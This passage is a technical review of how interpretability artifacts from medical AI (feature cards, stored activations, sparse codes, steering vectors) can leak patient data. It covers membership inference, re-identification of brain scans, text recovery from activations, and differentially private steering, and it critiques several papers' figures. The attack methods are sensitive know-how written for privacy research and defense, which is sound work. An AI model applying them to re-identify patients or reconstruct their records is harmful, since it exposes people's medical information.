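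Later attacks found leaks that this one missed. In one attack from *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, the attacker trains other models with and without the suspected record and compares their explanations. On a set of small photographs, this attack identified 2.5% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.12% for Shokri and colleagues' method. Fine-tuning with differential privacy greatly weakened the newer attacks.

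*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three image data sets, using an attack that saw only the explanations. The attack first learns what explanations look like for training images (members) and for other images (non-members). The non-members it learned from came from the same source as the members in an initial version, and from a different source in the main version. The table gives the share of training images that the attack detected on one data set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where guessing would also detect 0.1%.

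| Explanation method | Non-members from the same source | Non-members from a different source | After adjusting the method's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.07% | 10.38% | 0.84% |
| LIME | 0.37% | 10.26% | 0.12% |
| SHAP | 0.41% | 5.04% | 0.00% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52% | 4.88% | 0.34% |

The large gap between the first two columns is a reason for caution, because an attack trained on two different kinds of images may partly learn to tell them apart. Ben Hmida and colleagues also reported the best of 20 random starts and let the attacker train on part of the real training set. Without that overlap, detection with LIME fell from 10.26% to 4.6%, though it rose slightly with some other methods.

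Their defenses adjust an explanation method's settings or, for methods without settings, cut off extreme scores, delete weak ones and add noise. They report that these defenses reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by less than 3.3% on average. They tuned them against their own attack and acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee, so another attack might still succeed.

These detection rates don't apply to published labels. In all of these attacks, someone submits a chosen record and receives an explanation of that record, whereas a label is the same for every reader. The attacks are more relevant to a hosted tool like Neuronpedia, where visitors can run their own text and see which features fire. Someone could try a similar attack using the strengths of those features, but it would have to be tested separately, because feature strengths measure what a model represents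 rather than what influenced its answer. The defenses also apply only partly. Adding noise to a card's averages could help hide one patient's contribution, but it wouldn't protect a patient whose record is quoted on the card.

The evidence on explanations that display training records applies much more directly. Shokri and colleagues studied a tool that explains a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. They trained simple models on 2,000 records of diabetic patients and asked the tool to explain the model's prediction for each one. When the tool showed five records at a time, 63% of the records appeared in their own explanations. There were no false positives, because the tool shows only training records. By choosing their queries carefully, the researchers recovered about 81 of the 2,000 patient records, and 1,790 of 1,800 training images in another data set.

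Unusual people were often more exposed. Records appeared for all the children up to the age of 10, who made up 0.2% of the patient data, but that was only about four children in each training set. The examples on a feature card are also extreme cases, because researchers choose the ones that activate the feature most strongly, so they may over-represent unusual patients too. Shokri and colleagues had to query a model to bring up those records, but anyone can read a published card.

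## What stored activations reveal about individual people

A feature card shows a few records at most, while a file of stored activations covers every record run through the model. In experiments, researchers have used such files to match brain scans to other scans of the same person and to recover a text's original words from its activations.

### Why people share activations

A hospital that publishes the activations it collected to train an SAE saves other groups from computing their own and lets them check its results on the same data. Activations can also replace data that a hospital can't release. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly use embeddings to share information from medical images without exposing the scans. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and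 colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons for sharing activations: safety auditors inspect them for signs of factual errors or jailbreaks, and some services run a model's first layers on the user's device and send only the activations to a server.

These uses are safe only if people can't learn about an individual from the stored activations. But the model computes each activation from one scan, or from one note up to a given token, so the activation is more like a translation of that record, whereas an SAE's weights summarize many people. An activation can reveal information about a patient even if the model never memorized the patient's data or saw it in training, so training the model with differential privacy wouldn't help.

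### Matching brain scans

Bajar and colleagues imagined a hospital that publishes one embedding per brain scan and withholds the scans and names. The attacker has the embeddings, the public encoder (the network that computed them) and other scans of some of the same people, perhaps from another clinic. They run their own scans through the encoder and match each published embedding to the most similar of their own. The study measured the similarity of embeddings $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ as

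$$s(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{z}') = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_k \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{|z_k| + |z'_k|}}.$$

Suppose a published embedding is $(2, 6)$, and the attacker's scans of Anna, Ben and Carla give $(3, 6)$, $(6, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$. Anna's sum is $1/5 + 0 = 0.2$, so her similarity is $1/1.2 = 0.83$. Ben's similarity is 0.50 and Carla's is 0.67, so the attacker picks Anna. If the clinic's scans had no names attached, the attacker would learn only that two records belong to the same person, which could still let them combine the details in both.

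The team tested five encoders on two public collections that none of the encoders had been trained on. OASIS-2 has 150 people with two to five scans each. MIRIAD has 523 scans of 69 people, after the team removed 185 repeat scans from the same sessions. The team treated each scan in turn as the published one and gave the attacker all the others in its collection. They also trained classifiers to predict a person's sex from an embedding, and tested them on people who weren't in the classifiers' training data. The table shows the share of scans matched to the right person and the balanced accuracy for sex, which is the average of the accuracies for women and for men.

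| Encoder | Training images | Right person, OASIS-2 | Right person, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain MRI | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| DINO-ViT | Natural images | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain MRI | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain MRI | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D | Various medical scans | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |

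Random guessing would find the right person less than 1.5% of the time in either collection. None of these encoders was trained to recognize patients, and DINO-ViT's training data contained no medical images. Their embeddings probably identify people because brain anatomy differs between people and changes slowly, so an encoder that captures anatomy well also captures what distinguishes one person from another. Just 15 standard anatomical measurements, with no learned embedding, identified the right person for 75.0% of scans in OASIS-2 and 99.9% in MIRIAD.

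Chest X-rays, like brain images, can be used to re-identify patients. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two X-rays came from the same person. It was right 95.6% of the time on a collection covering 30,805 patients, although it had the images themselves rather than stored activations and was trained for the task.

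Predicting a patient's sex requires labeled scans of other people but not another scan of the patient. Sex is rarely a secret, but an attacker could try to predict a diagnosis the same way, which Bajar and colleagues did not test. A hospital that tested only for matching or only for sex prediction could easily choose the wrong encoder, because AnatCL had the worst matching risk but revealed the least about sex, while SAM-Med3D had the best result on matching risk but still revealed a lot about sex.

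### How far the brain scan result extends

A real attacker would usually have to search through many more people. Suppose the right scan ranks first 99% of the time against 68 other people, each with the same independent chance of outranking it. That chance is then about 0.015%, and against 9,999 other people the right scan would rank first only about 23% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because matching errors tend to concentrate on a few unusual scans. Even 23% is far above the 0.01% expected from guessing.

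The experiment also gave the attacker another scan of every patient. In the example above, an attacker without Anna's scan would have wrongly picked Carla. An attacker who doesn't know which patients appear in both collections needs a similarity threshold to reject poor matches, and the matching rates don't show how well such a threshold would work.

Matching people is easier in MIRIAD than in OASIS-2, partly because MIRIAD has more scans per person, taken closer together. When the team kept a random two to five scans per person, AnatCL's matching rate fell only from 99.4% to 99.0%, but SAM-Med3D's fell from 77.5% to 59.1%. (These figures come from the paper's tables; its text gives higher ones for SAM-Med3D.) Both collections include people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people, and this mix may make brains easier to tell apart than they would be among patients with similar health.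 Each collection's scans also come from one research project, whereas an attacker's might come from a different machine at another hospital. Bajar and colleagues mention a dispute over an earlier study of eye scans and chest X-rays, whose critics attributed its matches to near-identical images.

Despite these limits, the OASIS-2 result is strong evidence that releasing embeddings instead of scans doesn't make patients anonymous. AnatCL matched more than nine in ten of the OASIS-2 scans, even though they were often taken years apart.

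### Turning activations back into text

With text, an attacker may not need a second record of the person. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost never give a language model the same activation at their last token. Their theorem covers decoder-only models, the kind behind most chatbots, under standard training. An activation is a smooth function of the model's weights, so the weight settings that give two particular texts the same activation form a vanishingly thin set. Random initial weights fall outside this set with probability one, and training by gradient descent doesn't move them into it. The team also compared the activations of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same.

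They then built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the text one token at a time. The activation at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. Suppose an attacker has already recovered "The patient has", and the next stored activation is $(1.0, 2.0)$. The attacker runs the model on that phrase followed by each candidate word. If "diabetes" gives $(1.6, 2.8)$, "gout" gives $(4.0, 1.0)$ and "asthma" gives exactly $(1.0, 2.0)$, the next word is "asthma", and the attacker moves on to the following position. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per text.

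SIPIT requires the model's weights, a known layer and the activation at every position. In theory, the last activation alone determines the entire text, but Nikolaou and colleagues had no efficient way to recover the text from it. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained networks to reconstruct text from GPT-2 Small's activations, using either every position or only the last. With the activations at all 32 positions, the network reproduced 94% of passages exactly. With only the last activation, it reproduced none exactly and got about 8% of tokens right.

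A single vector can still reveal a short text if the model was designed to represent a whole passage as one vector. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered 47.4% of a set of health-related instructions from a commercial model's embeddings, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

Shuffling the activations before publishing them would still allow SAE training, which treats each token's activation separately, but it probably wouldn't protect the text much if the activations are exact. Each activation reflects all the text before it, so an attacker could try every possible next token after a recovered phrase and search the whole file for a matching activation. Publishing only a few random positions from each note would be a bigger obstacle, because the attacker would have to guess the missing words. Neither approach seems to have been tested.

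Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, found that the most sensitive words can be the easiest to recover. Using a slower method than SIPIT, they recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token texts exactly. In a less thorough run, most errors involved common tokens such as "the", "of" and commas, which GPT-2 represents very similarly. The method recovered proper nouns, technical terms and digits more reliably. An attacker could also tell when a recovery had failed, because a wrong token produced a clear mismatch with the stored activations from that position on.

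Long medical texts can also be approximately recovered from activations. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation prompt from a middle layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring 86.9 out of 100 on a token-matching measure that penalizes both missing and wrong tokens. Keeping the weights secret might not prevent such recovery. In another of their attacks, the attacker didn't have the weights but could obtain activations for their own texts, and used them to train a model that translates activations into text. That model scored 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens.

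### Rounding and noise

The exact match that SIPIT looks for leaves some room for error. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens at a position. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that recovery still succeeds if the error in the stored activation is shorter than

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

In the example, "asthma" and "diabetes" are the closest pair, 1.0 apart, so an error shorter than 0.5 can't change the answer. If noise moved the stored activation to $(1.2, 2.1)$, it would be 0.22 from "asthma" and 0.81 from "diabetes". With a larger error, an attacker might still guess correctly, but that is no longer guaranteed.

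Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered every text they tried from two larger models whose weights were rounded to four bits. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a different defense, rounding the activations. Rounding to eight bits barely hindered the attack. Rounding to four bits reduced recovery considerably but badly damaged the text the model then wrote. The attack still recovered 87.7% of tokens after a small amount of random noise was added.

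The right amount of noise depends on the model. *DeepInvert* (2026) describes one defense that added noise with an average size of 0.056 to two models. Activations averaged 0.366 in Llama 3 8B, about 6.5 times the noise. They averaged only 0.084 in Qwen3.5-27B, or 1.5 times the noise, and the attack worked less well there. A publisher who copied a noise setting from a paper on another model could therefore get far less protection than expected.

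Bell tested 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise to find one that kept activations both useful and private. The attacker saw one noisy activation and had to pick the right text from 50,000 candidates. Bell counted a combination as useful if the model's top prediction stayed the same at least half the time, and as private if the attacker succeeded at most half the time. No combination met both of these undemanding standards. One type of noise, concentrated on the numbers that matter least to the model's predictions, reduced exact recovery of the 32-token passages from 94% to zero, but it also made the activations much less useful.

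This is roughly what one would expect, because an activation describes a single record and the noise has to hide nearly everything that makes it informative, whereas in a hospital's published average it has to hide only one patient's share. However, Bell's tests measured next-word prediction, and noisy activations might still be good enough for training an SAE.

### Sparse codes and averages

A hospital could publish SAE feature strengths instead of full activations, but we can mostly only infer whether this would protect patients. Antal and colleagues' SAE leaves only 0.2% of the variance in activations unexplained, so anyone with the feature strengths and the decoder can rebuild each activation almost completely. The reconstruction error is typically about 4.5% of the activation's distance from the average, since $\sqrt{0.002} \approx 0.045$. If the error is less than half the distance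 between the activations of the closest candidate inputs, an attacker could still recover the input. Leaving out the error may also remove some evidence that a record was in the training data, but that does little for a patient whose record the attacker can read.

In a related measurement, Bell used a transcoder on GPT-2 and recorded only which features were on or off. Replacing the last token with the alternative that gave the most similar pattern switched 37 features in the median text. Changing "In the year 2025" to "In the year 2026" switched 3,743 features, and changing "She walked to the store" to "He walked to the store" switched 454. The pattern therefore changes with details such as dates and sex, though Bell did not try to recover text from it.

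Direct comparisons of sparse codes with full activations have measured how useful they are. Sainsbury and colleagues used both to predict deaths from hospital records. The sparse codes reached an AUROC of 0.871 on one data set, compared with 0.880 for the full activations, and 0.836 on another, compared with 0.914. The codes lost some information about patients but kept a lot of it. No one seems to have tested whether they keep enough to identify a patient, although someone could repeat Bajar and colleagues' matching test using SAE codes.

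Averages over many patients offer real protection because no published number corresponds to a single scan or note. The main remaining risk is membership inference.

A simple calculation shows how the risk falls with the size of the group. Suppose each patient's embedding has $d$ independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a hospital publishes the average of $n$ embeddings. An attacker multiplies each number in a suspected patient's embedding by the matching number in the average and adds up the results. The total is around $d/n$ for members and around zero for everyone else, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ in both cases. The two groups are therefore

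$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

standard deviations apart. AnatCL's embeddings have 512 numbers, so with 50 patients the gap is 3.2 standard deviations, and the attack would detect just over half of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 5,000 patients the gap is 0.32, and it would detect about 0.3%. Real embeddings would probably leak less, because their numbers are correlated and the attacker may have only a different scan of the patient. Nobody appears to have run this attack on averaged activations from medical models, or to have compared full activations, sparse codes and averages on the same patients. The calculation also assumes that every patient counts equally, so it understates the risk to anyone who contributed many records to the average.

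## What steering vectors reveal about the data they were made from

Most steering vectors are averages over pairs of example texts. If a hospital makes one vector from a thousand patients' consultations, each patient contributes only a thousandth of it, which helps protect their privacy. This protection is weak if the group is small, and it disappears if the hospital publishes two versions that differ by one patient.

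### Subtracting one version from another

Let $d_i$ be the difference in activations that pair $i$ contributes, and $v_n$ the average of the first $n$ differences. Multiplying $v_n$ by $n$ gives the sum of all $n$ contributions, and multiplying $v_{n-1}$ by $n-1$ gives the sum of all but the last. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$n\,v_n - (n-1)\,v_{n-1} = d_n.$$

Suppose a clinic publishes a steering vector averaged over four consultations, $(1.0, 2.0)$, and adding a fifth later changes it to $(1.4, 1.6)$. Anyone with both files can compute $5 \times (1.4, 1.6) - 4 \times (1.0, 2.0) = (3, 0)$, which is the fifth consultation's contribution. If a patient withdraws consent and the clinic republishes the vector without that patient's consultation, the same subtraction reveals what the removed consultation contributed. If ten patients join or leave at once, an attacker gets only the sum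 of their contributions, so rare updates in large batches are safer than frequent small ones.

Turning the recovered contribution, a list of numbers, back into text is probably hard. Bell's networks could not reproduce any complete passage from a single last-token activation, and here the attacker has only the difference between two such activations. Confirming a guess is much easier for someone who has the model. They can run the suspected prompt with each of the two completions, subtract the activations and compare the result with $d_n$. If they know everything except the diagnosis, they can try 50 conditions, and only the right one should match exactly, whereas a membership score might be high for all 50.

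Rounding the published numbers gives limited protection. With 1,000 pairs, the subtraction magnifies rounding errors about a thousandfold. Numbers near 1 in a common 16-bit format carry errors of up to 0.0005, so each recovered number could be off by as much as 1. But a vector from one layer of Llama-2 7B has 4,096 numbers, and a suspected record would still match the recovered vector far better than an unrelated one would. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before publishing prevents the exact subtraction, but $d_n$ still lies in the plane containing both published vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated record would almost never fall close to that plane.

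### Detecting a planted phrase

An attacker with access to only one version needs a statistical test. Goel and colleagues built what they describe as the first membership test for steered models. They planted an invented fact in the example pairs and checked whether the steered model repeated it. In one case, they planted a question about the location of the fictional place Velora, tagged it with the word "Vessel", and made "Vastraa" the wanted answer and "Vellith" the unwanted one.

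In each trial, a coin flip decided which of two invented answers went into the examples. The researchers then made the vector, steered the model with it, put the tag word in a prompt and generated 100 outputs. They concluded that the answer they were testing for was the planted one if it appeared in more than 40 outputs on Llama-2 7B, or more than 70 on Qwen-2.5 7B.

In 1,000 trials using a set of 1,000 pairs about hallucination, with ordinary vectors on Llama-2 7B, the test had a false-positive rate of 4.0% and missed 1.8% of the planted answers. On Qwen, the false-positive rate was 2.0% and the test missed 0.5%. This accuracy is surprising because each pair contributes only 0.1% of the average.

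The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the tag word and both possible answers. The words were also invented, so the model had no earlier knowledge of them that could interfere with the vector. The experiment ran about 500 trials for each answer, which is too few to measure how many members the test would find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because a single false alarm is a rate of about 0.2%.

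In *PrivSV*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues adapted the test to compare vectors made with and without a planted phrase. The test had a 5% false-positive rate and a 25% false-negative rate on a noise-free version of their own vectors for Qwen. They also describe a hypothetical hospital that sends a vector to an outside company, whose chatbot then reveals that a patient called Bob has diabetes. However, neither team extracted a fact that the attacker did not already suspect.

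Both teams' tests rely on text from the steered model. If the hospital published the vector itself, an attacker could add it to a downloaded model at any strength, generate as many outputs as they liked, and keep the file to compare with later versions. They could also test whether a suspected pair was used by taking the dot product of its contribution and the vector. Under the same idealized assumptions as the calculation for averaged embeddings, with a vector of 4,096 numbers made from 1,000 pairs, members would score about 2.0 standard deviations higher than non-members. The attack would then detect about 14% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 100 pairs, the gap would be 6.4 standard deviations and the attack would detect nearly all members. Neither team tried this attack, and correlations in real activations would weaken it.

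### Hiding one pair with noise

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, Private Steering for LLM Alignment (PSA), makes a steering vector with differential privacy. It first limits the influence of each pair by replacing $d_i$ with

$$\bar{d}_i = \frac{d_i}{\max(C, \lVert d_i \rVert)},$$

where $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is the length of $d_i$ and $C$ is a fixed threshold. No contribution can then be longer than 1. With $C = 5$, a contribution of $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. One of $(6, 8)$ is twice as long but becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ as well, while $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.2, 0)$. The publisher should not set $C$ to the longest contribution in the private data, because that length would itself reveal something about one record. Goel and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small public data set.

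PSA then averages the contributions, here to about $(0.47, 0.53)$, and adds normally distributed noise to every number. The noise has standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}.$$

The factor $2/n$ is the most that replacing one pair can move the average, which happens when the new contribution points in exactly the opposite direction to the old one. The publisher adds the noise once, before anyone uses the vector, so the steered model can answer any number of questions without weakening the guarantee. If the publisher makes vectors for several layers, however, the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the layers' $\varepsilon$ values, and likewise for $\delta$.

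In their main experiments, Goel and colleagues used noise of 0.02 with $\delta = 1/(5n)$ and gave privacy figures for five layers. The table applies the formula to those settings. The last column shows the largest share of members any attack could detect at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That share is calculated from the exact properties of normal noise and doesn't depend on the formula.

| Pairs | Epsilon per layer | Epsilon for five layers | Highest possible detection rate |
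|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| 408 | 0.97 | 4.9 | 0.6% |
| 290 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 1.0% |
| 128 | 2.9 | 14 | 9% |
| 20 | 15.5 | 78 | almost 100% |

Goel and colleagues used the sets of 1,000, 408 and 290 pairs, and they report slightly lower epsilons for them. The other two rows are hypothetical.

### Small patient groups

The noise has the same standard deviation, 0.02, in every row, but one patient's influence is 50 times larger in a group of 20 than in a group of 1,000. Replacing one of 1,000 pairs moves a layer's vector by at most 0.002, which is easy to hide in that noise. Replacing one of 20 pairs can move it by 0.1, five times the standard deviation.

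The epsilon of 15.5 is also too low. Goel and colleagues state the noise formula for any epsilon above zero, but the standard proof covers only values below 1. An exact calculation for 20 pairs, with the same $\delta$ of 0.01, gives an epsilon of about 23 per layer. For 1,000 pairs, the formula overestimates epsilon, giving 0.42 when the exact value is about 0.26. A clinic that applied the formula to data from 20 rare-disease patients would therefore get an invalid privacy guarantee.

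To lower epsilon to 1 per layer for 20 patients, the clinic would need noise of about 0.31, nearly four times the highest level Goel and colleagues tested. If it kept the noise at 0.02, it would need about 400 patients. The clinic should probably keep the vector private or make it from invented consultations.

PSA adds enough noise to hide the influence of a single pair, but one patient may have contributed many pairs. If a patient supplied 14 of 1,000 pairs, the noise would have to hide an influence 14 times larger than it was designed for, and the highest possible detection rate for that patient would rise from 0.2% to about 52%. The publisher can avoid this by averaging each patient's contributions into one vector before limiting its length, and by counting patients instead of pairs in the formula.

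The choice of $\delta$ also matters, because $1/(5n)$ per layer adds up to $1/n$ over five layers. An algorithm that printed one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy DP with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$. PSA doesn't do this, but a hospital has little reason to accept a limit weak enough to allow it. With 1,000 pairs, reducing $\delta$ to one in a million per layer would raise $\varepsilon$ only from 0.42 to 0.53 for the same noise.

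### What the noise costs

Noise of 0.02 in each of 4,096 numbers has a total length of about 1.3, while the average it protects can't be longer than 1. The vector can still work because the noise points in a random direction, so only about 0.02 of it lies along the direction that produces the behavior the publisher wants.

Goel and colleagues tested PSA on seven behaviors, including refusal and hallucination, in four models. They report results close to those of ordinary steering, and in a few cases better. Llama-2's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.3 to 1.2 points lower with PSA than with ordinary steering. The loss was greater in small models.

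When the team raised the noise from 0.02 to 0.08, the share of questions on which Llama-2 chose the intended answer fell from 68.1% to 60.3% for sycophancy and from 88.4% to 81.4% for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). At a noise level of 0.06, a model steered with the sycophancy vector responded to a question about the capital of France with further questions, such as what currency France uses.

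Yang and colleagues got much worse results when they tested PSA with epsilon set to 2. On refusal questions, the Mistral model chose the intended answer 70% of the time without steering, 84% with an ordinary vector and only 48% with PSA. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 89%, 90% and 62%. The privacy setting may explain part of the difference. The refusal set has 408 pairs, so if the epsilon of 2 covers all layers together, PSA would need more than twice the noise that Goel and colleagues used. But when Goel and colleagues tripled their noise, Llama-2's refusal score fell by less than two points, so the extra noise probably doesn't explain all of it. Yang and colleagues also steered different layers and were testing a competitor to their own method.

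Their method, PrivSV, compresses the vector to 64 numbers, adds noise, expands it again and blends it with a reference vector made from invented prompts. It scored 98% on the same Mistral test. Its epsilon of 2 means something different from PSA's because PrivSV's privacy limit depends on how far apart two vectors are. For vectors at distance 3, the probability of an outcome can differ by a factor of up to $e^{2 \times 3}$, or about 400. Two versions of a vector whose data differ by one patient should be much closer than that, so their limit is tighter. But PrivSV adds the noise after compression, so the limit applies to the original vectors only if compression never increases the distance between them, which Yang and colleagues don't show.

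A simpler solution may be to publish only the reference vector. In one of their comparisons, Mistral still scored 96% on refusal with a version of PrivSV that weighted the noisy private vector at 20% and the reference vector at 80%. They did not test the reference vector alone, but a publisher could. If a vector made entirely from invented prompts works well enough, there is no reason to use patients' records.

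### Checking the reported epsilons

Goel and colleagues also used the planted phrases to estimate how much privacy PSA provides in practice. If an attack has a false-positive rate FPR and a false-negative rate FNR, epsilon must be at least

$$\varepsilon_{\text{empirical}} = \max\left(\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right).$$

For the ordinary Llama-2 vectors, the larger term is $\ln(0.96/0.018)$, or 4.0, which is the value they report. The other values they report don't match their error rates, and neither does the one Yang and colleagues report for PrivSV.

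| Vector | Printed epsilon | Epsilon recomputed from the printed error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ordinary | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama-2, PSA | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen, PSA | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, PrivSV | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The only large mismatch between epsilon and the error rates is for the private Llama-2 vectors. The attack's false-positive rate on them was 10%, so an epsilon of 0.6 would mean it missed about 82% of the planted answers. Either the epsilon or an error rate must be wrong. Yang and colleagues reprint the row for Qwen with PSA, including the 1.6, but not the Llama-2 row, so their paper doesn't show which figure is wrong.

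The mismatch matters because Goel and colleagues conclude that PSA protects privacy better in practice than its theoretical epsilon of 2.0 suggests, and an estimate of 2.1 doesn't support that conclusion. The estimate doesn't disprove the guarantee either, because the 10% false-positive rate is based on only about 50 false alarms and could easily be off by a percentage point.

A more serious problem is that the attack worked better than the noise should allow. With 1,000 pairs and noise of 0.02 in five layers, no attack on a single changed pair can detect more than about 13% of members at a false-positive rate of 9%. The reported detection rate for Qwen with PSA is 50%, so the experiment must differ from its description. For example, the planted phrase may have altered more than one pair, or the researchers may have reused the same noise in every trial. Until someone reruns the test, its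 results are weak evidence about PSA.

Even a correct test of this kind only gives a lower bound on epsilon, and that bound depends on how well the planted records suit the attack. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) used records designed to be especially easy to memorize, and its audit still found a lower bound of only about 1 for a model trained with an epsilon of 4.

### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

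Some vectors come from comparing two models instead of two completions. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 random texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted the original version's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned version's, then averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five tokens.

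The researchers read these average vectors in two ways. One was Patchscope, a tool that inserts a vector into a prompt and records the words to which the model then assigns the highest probability. The other was steering, which adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, Patchscope produced words such as "Culinary". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cake baking method. Another model had learned a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences, and its vector still produced "cat" and "kitty".

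The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one was the cat model. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top words from Patchscope were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning.

To avoid relying on their own reading of the results, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A 2 required roughly the right subject, and a 4 required specific details. For comparison, other agents could only chat with the two versions of each model.

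| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

An attacker doesn't need the exact model that the developer started from. In tests on ten of these models, agents did about as well when the comparison was with the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot.

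Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every fine-tuning text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing "cakes" whatever it reads. When they replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along this direction with those of the original models, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning texts but improved on unrelated texts for two of the three models they tested.

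Mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts made a large difference, and with 40,000 web texts no agent averaged a grade above 2. But one Qwen model's vector still produced relevant words with 80,000 web texts. In a small Llama model, the traces dropped to the normal level with only 4,000 web texts, but the model also learned the intended facts less well. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

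### Disclosing a topic and disclosing a record

These results show that activation differences can disclose a topic, but not that anyone can recover a single training record. Even the specific details that earned a high grade, such as baking cakes at 450 degrees, came from sets of synthetic documents written around the same few facts. The researchers measured whether steered text resembled the training data overall, not whether it copied a particular document.

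The topic of the training data can still be sensitive. Suppose a hospital describes a model as trained on outpatient notes, but its activation differences show that nearly all the notes came from an addiction clinic. Anyone who knows that a colleague's notes were in the training set can guess why the colleague went to the hospital. If the notes cover only a dozen people with one rare disease, the topic alone comes close to describing the patients.

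Hiding the topic of the training data and protecting individual records require different measures. Differential privacy protects individual records, but a model trained with it could still reveal that its notes were about addiction. Mixing in web texts can hide the topic but doesn't guarantee any individual patient's privacy. A hospital that wants to do both needs both measures, or it can state the topic openly and concentrate on protecting the records.

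Anyone who has both versions of a model can compute these differences themselves, so publishing the vector matters more when the fine-tuned model is private. An outsider could then try Patchscope on the public original model, although Minder and colleagues used the fine-tuned model for their steering results.

### Vectors made from a model's own training data

Developers may have a reason to make steering vectors from private data even when substitute data is available. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Genesis Steering* that the examples that taught a model a behavior are a natural source for a vector that controls it. They prove that such a vector points in the most efficient direction for changing the behavior if the model's activations have a certain regular shape and the wanted and unwanted examples separate cleanly.

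One experiment tested steering vectors on Tülu-3-8B, a model whose fine-tuning data are public, and compared vectors made from its training data with vectors made from other data. Each vector was made from 128 examples of refusing a request and 128 of complying, all from one data set. Its score was the share of prompts on which it could reverse the model's usual response at one or more steering strengths, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. Vectors from three data sets used to train Tülu averaged 0.957, and vectors from four other data sets averaged 0.891.

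The gap is weak evidence for using a model's own data, because it also appeared in the control experiment. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have been trained on any of the seven data sets, the same three sets again did better, and the gap was larger, at 0.090 instead of 0.066. The three sets may contain better examples. Most of the gap on Tülu also comes from one weak outside data set, and the other three outside sets average 0.945. Within one source, examples that Tülu's developers left out of training scored 0.928, slightly above the 0.924 for those they used.

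A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that the notes it fine-tuned on will make the best steering vector. It can try public or synthetic examples first and measure any loss in steering performance.

Outsiders may try to imitate such vectors when a developer keeps the training data private. Bodin and colleagues ranked candidate examples by membership scores and made vectors from those most likely to have been in the training set. On Tülu, vectors from the top-ranked examples scored 0.974 to 0.979, compared with an average of 0.966 for vectors from random examples. On Llama, the top-ranked examples did worse than random ones, and one scoring method lowered the result from 0.943 to 0.489. The membership scores were also poor at identifying individual members, with an AUROC of only 0.516 to 0.540 when members and non-members came from the same source. A useful vector is therefore not evidence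 that the examples used to make it were in the training set.

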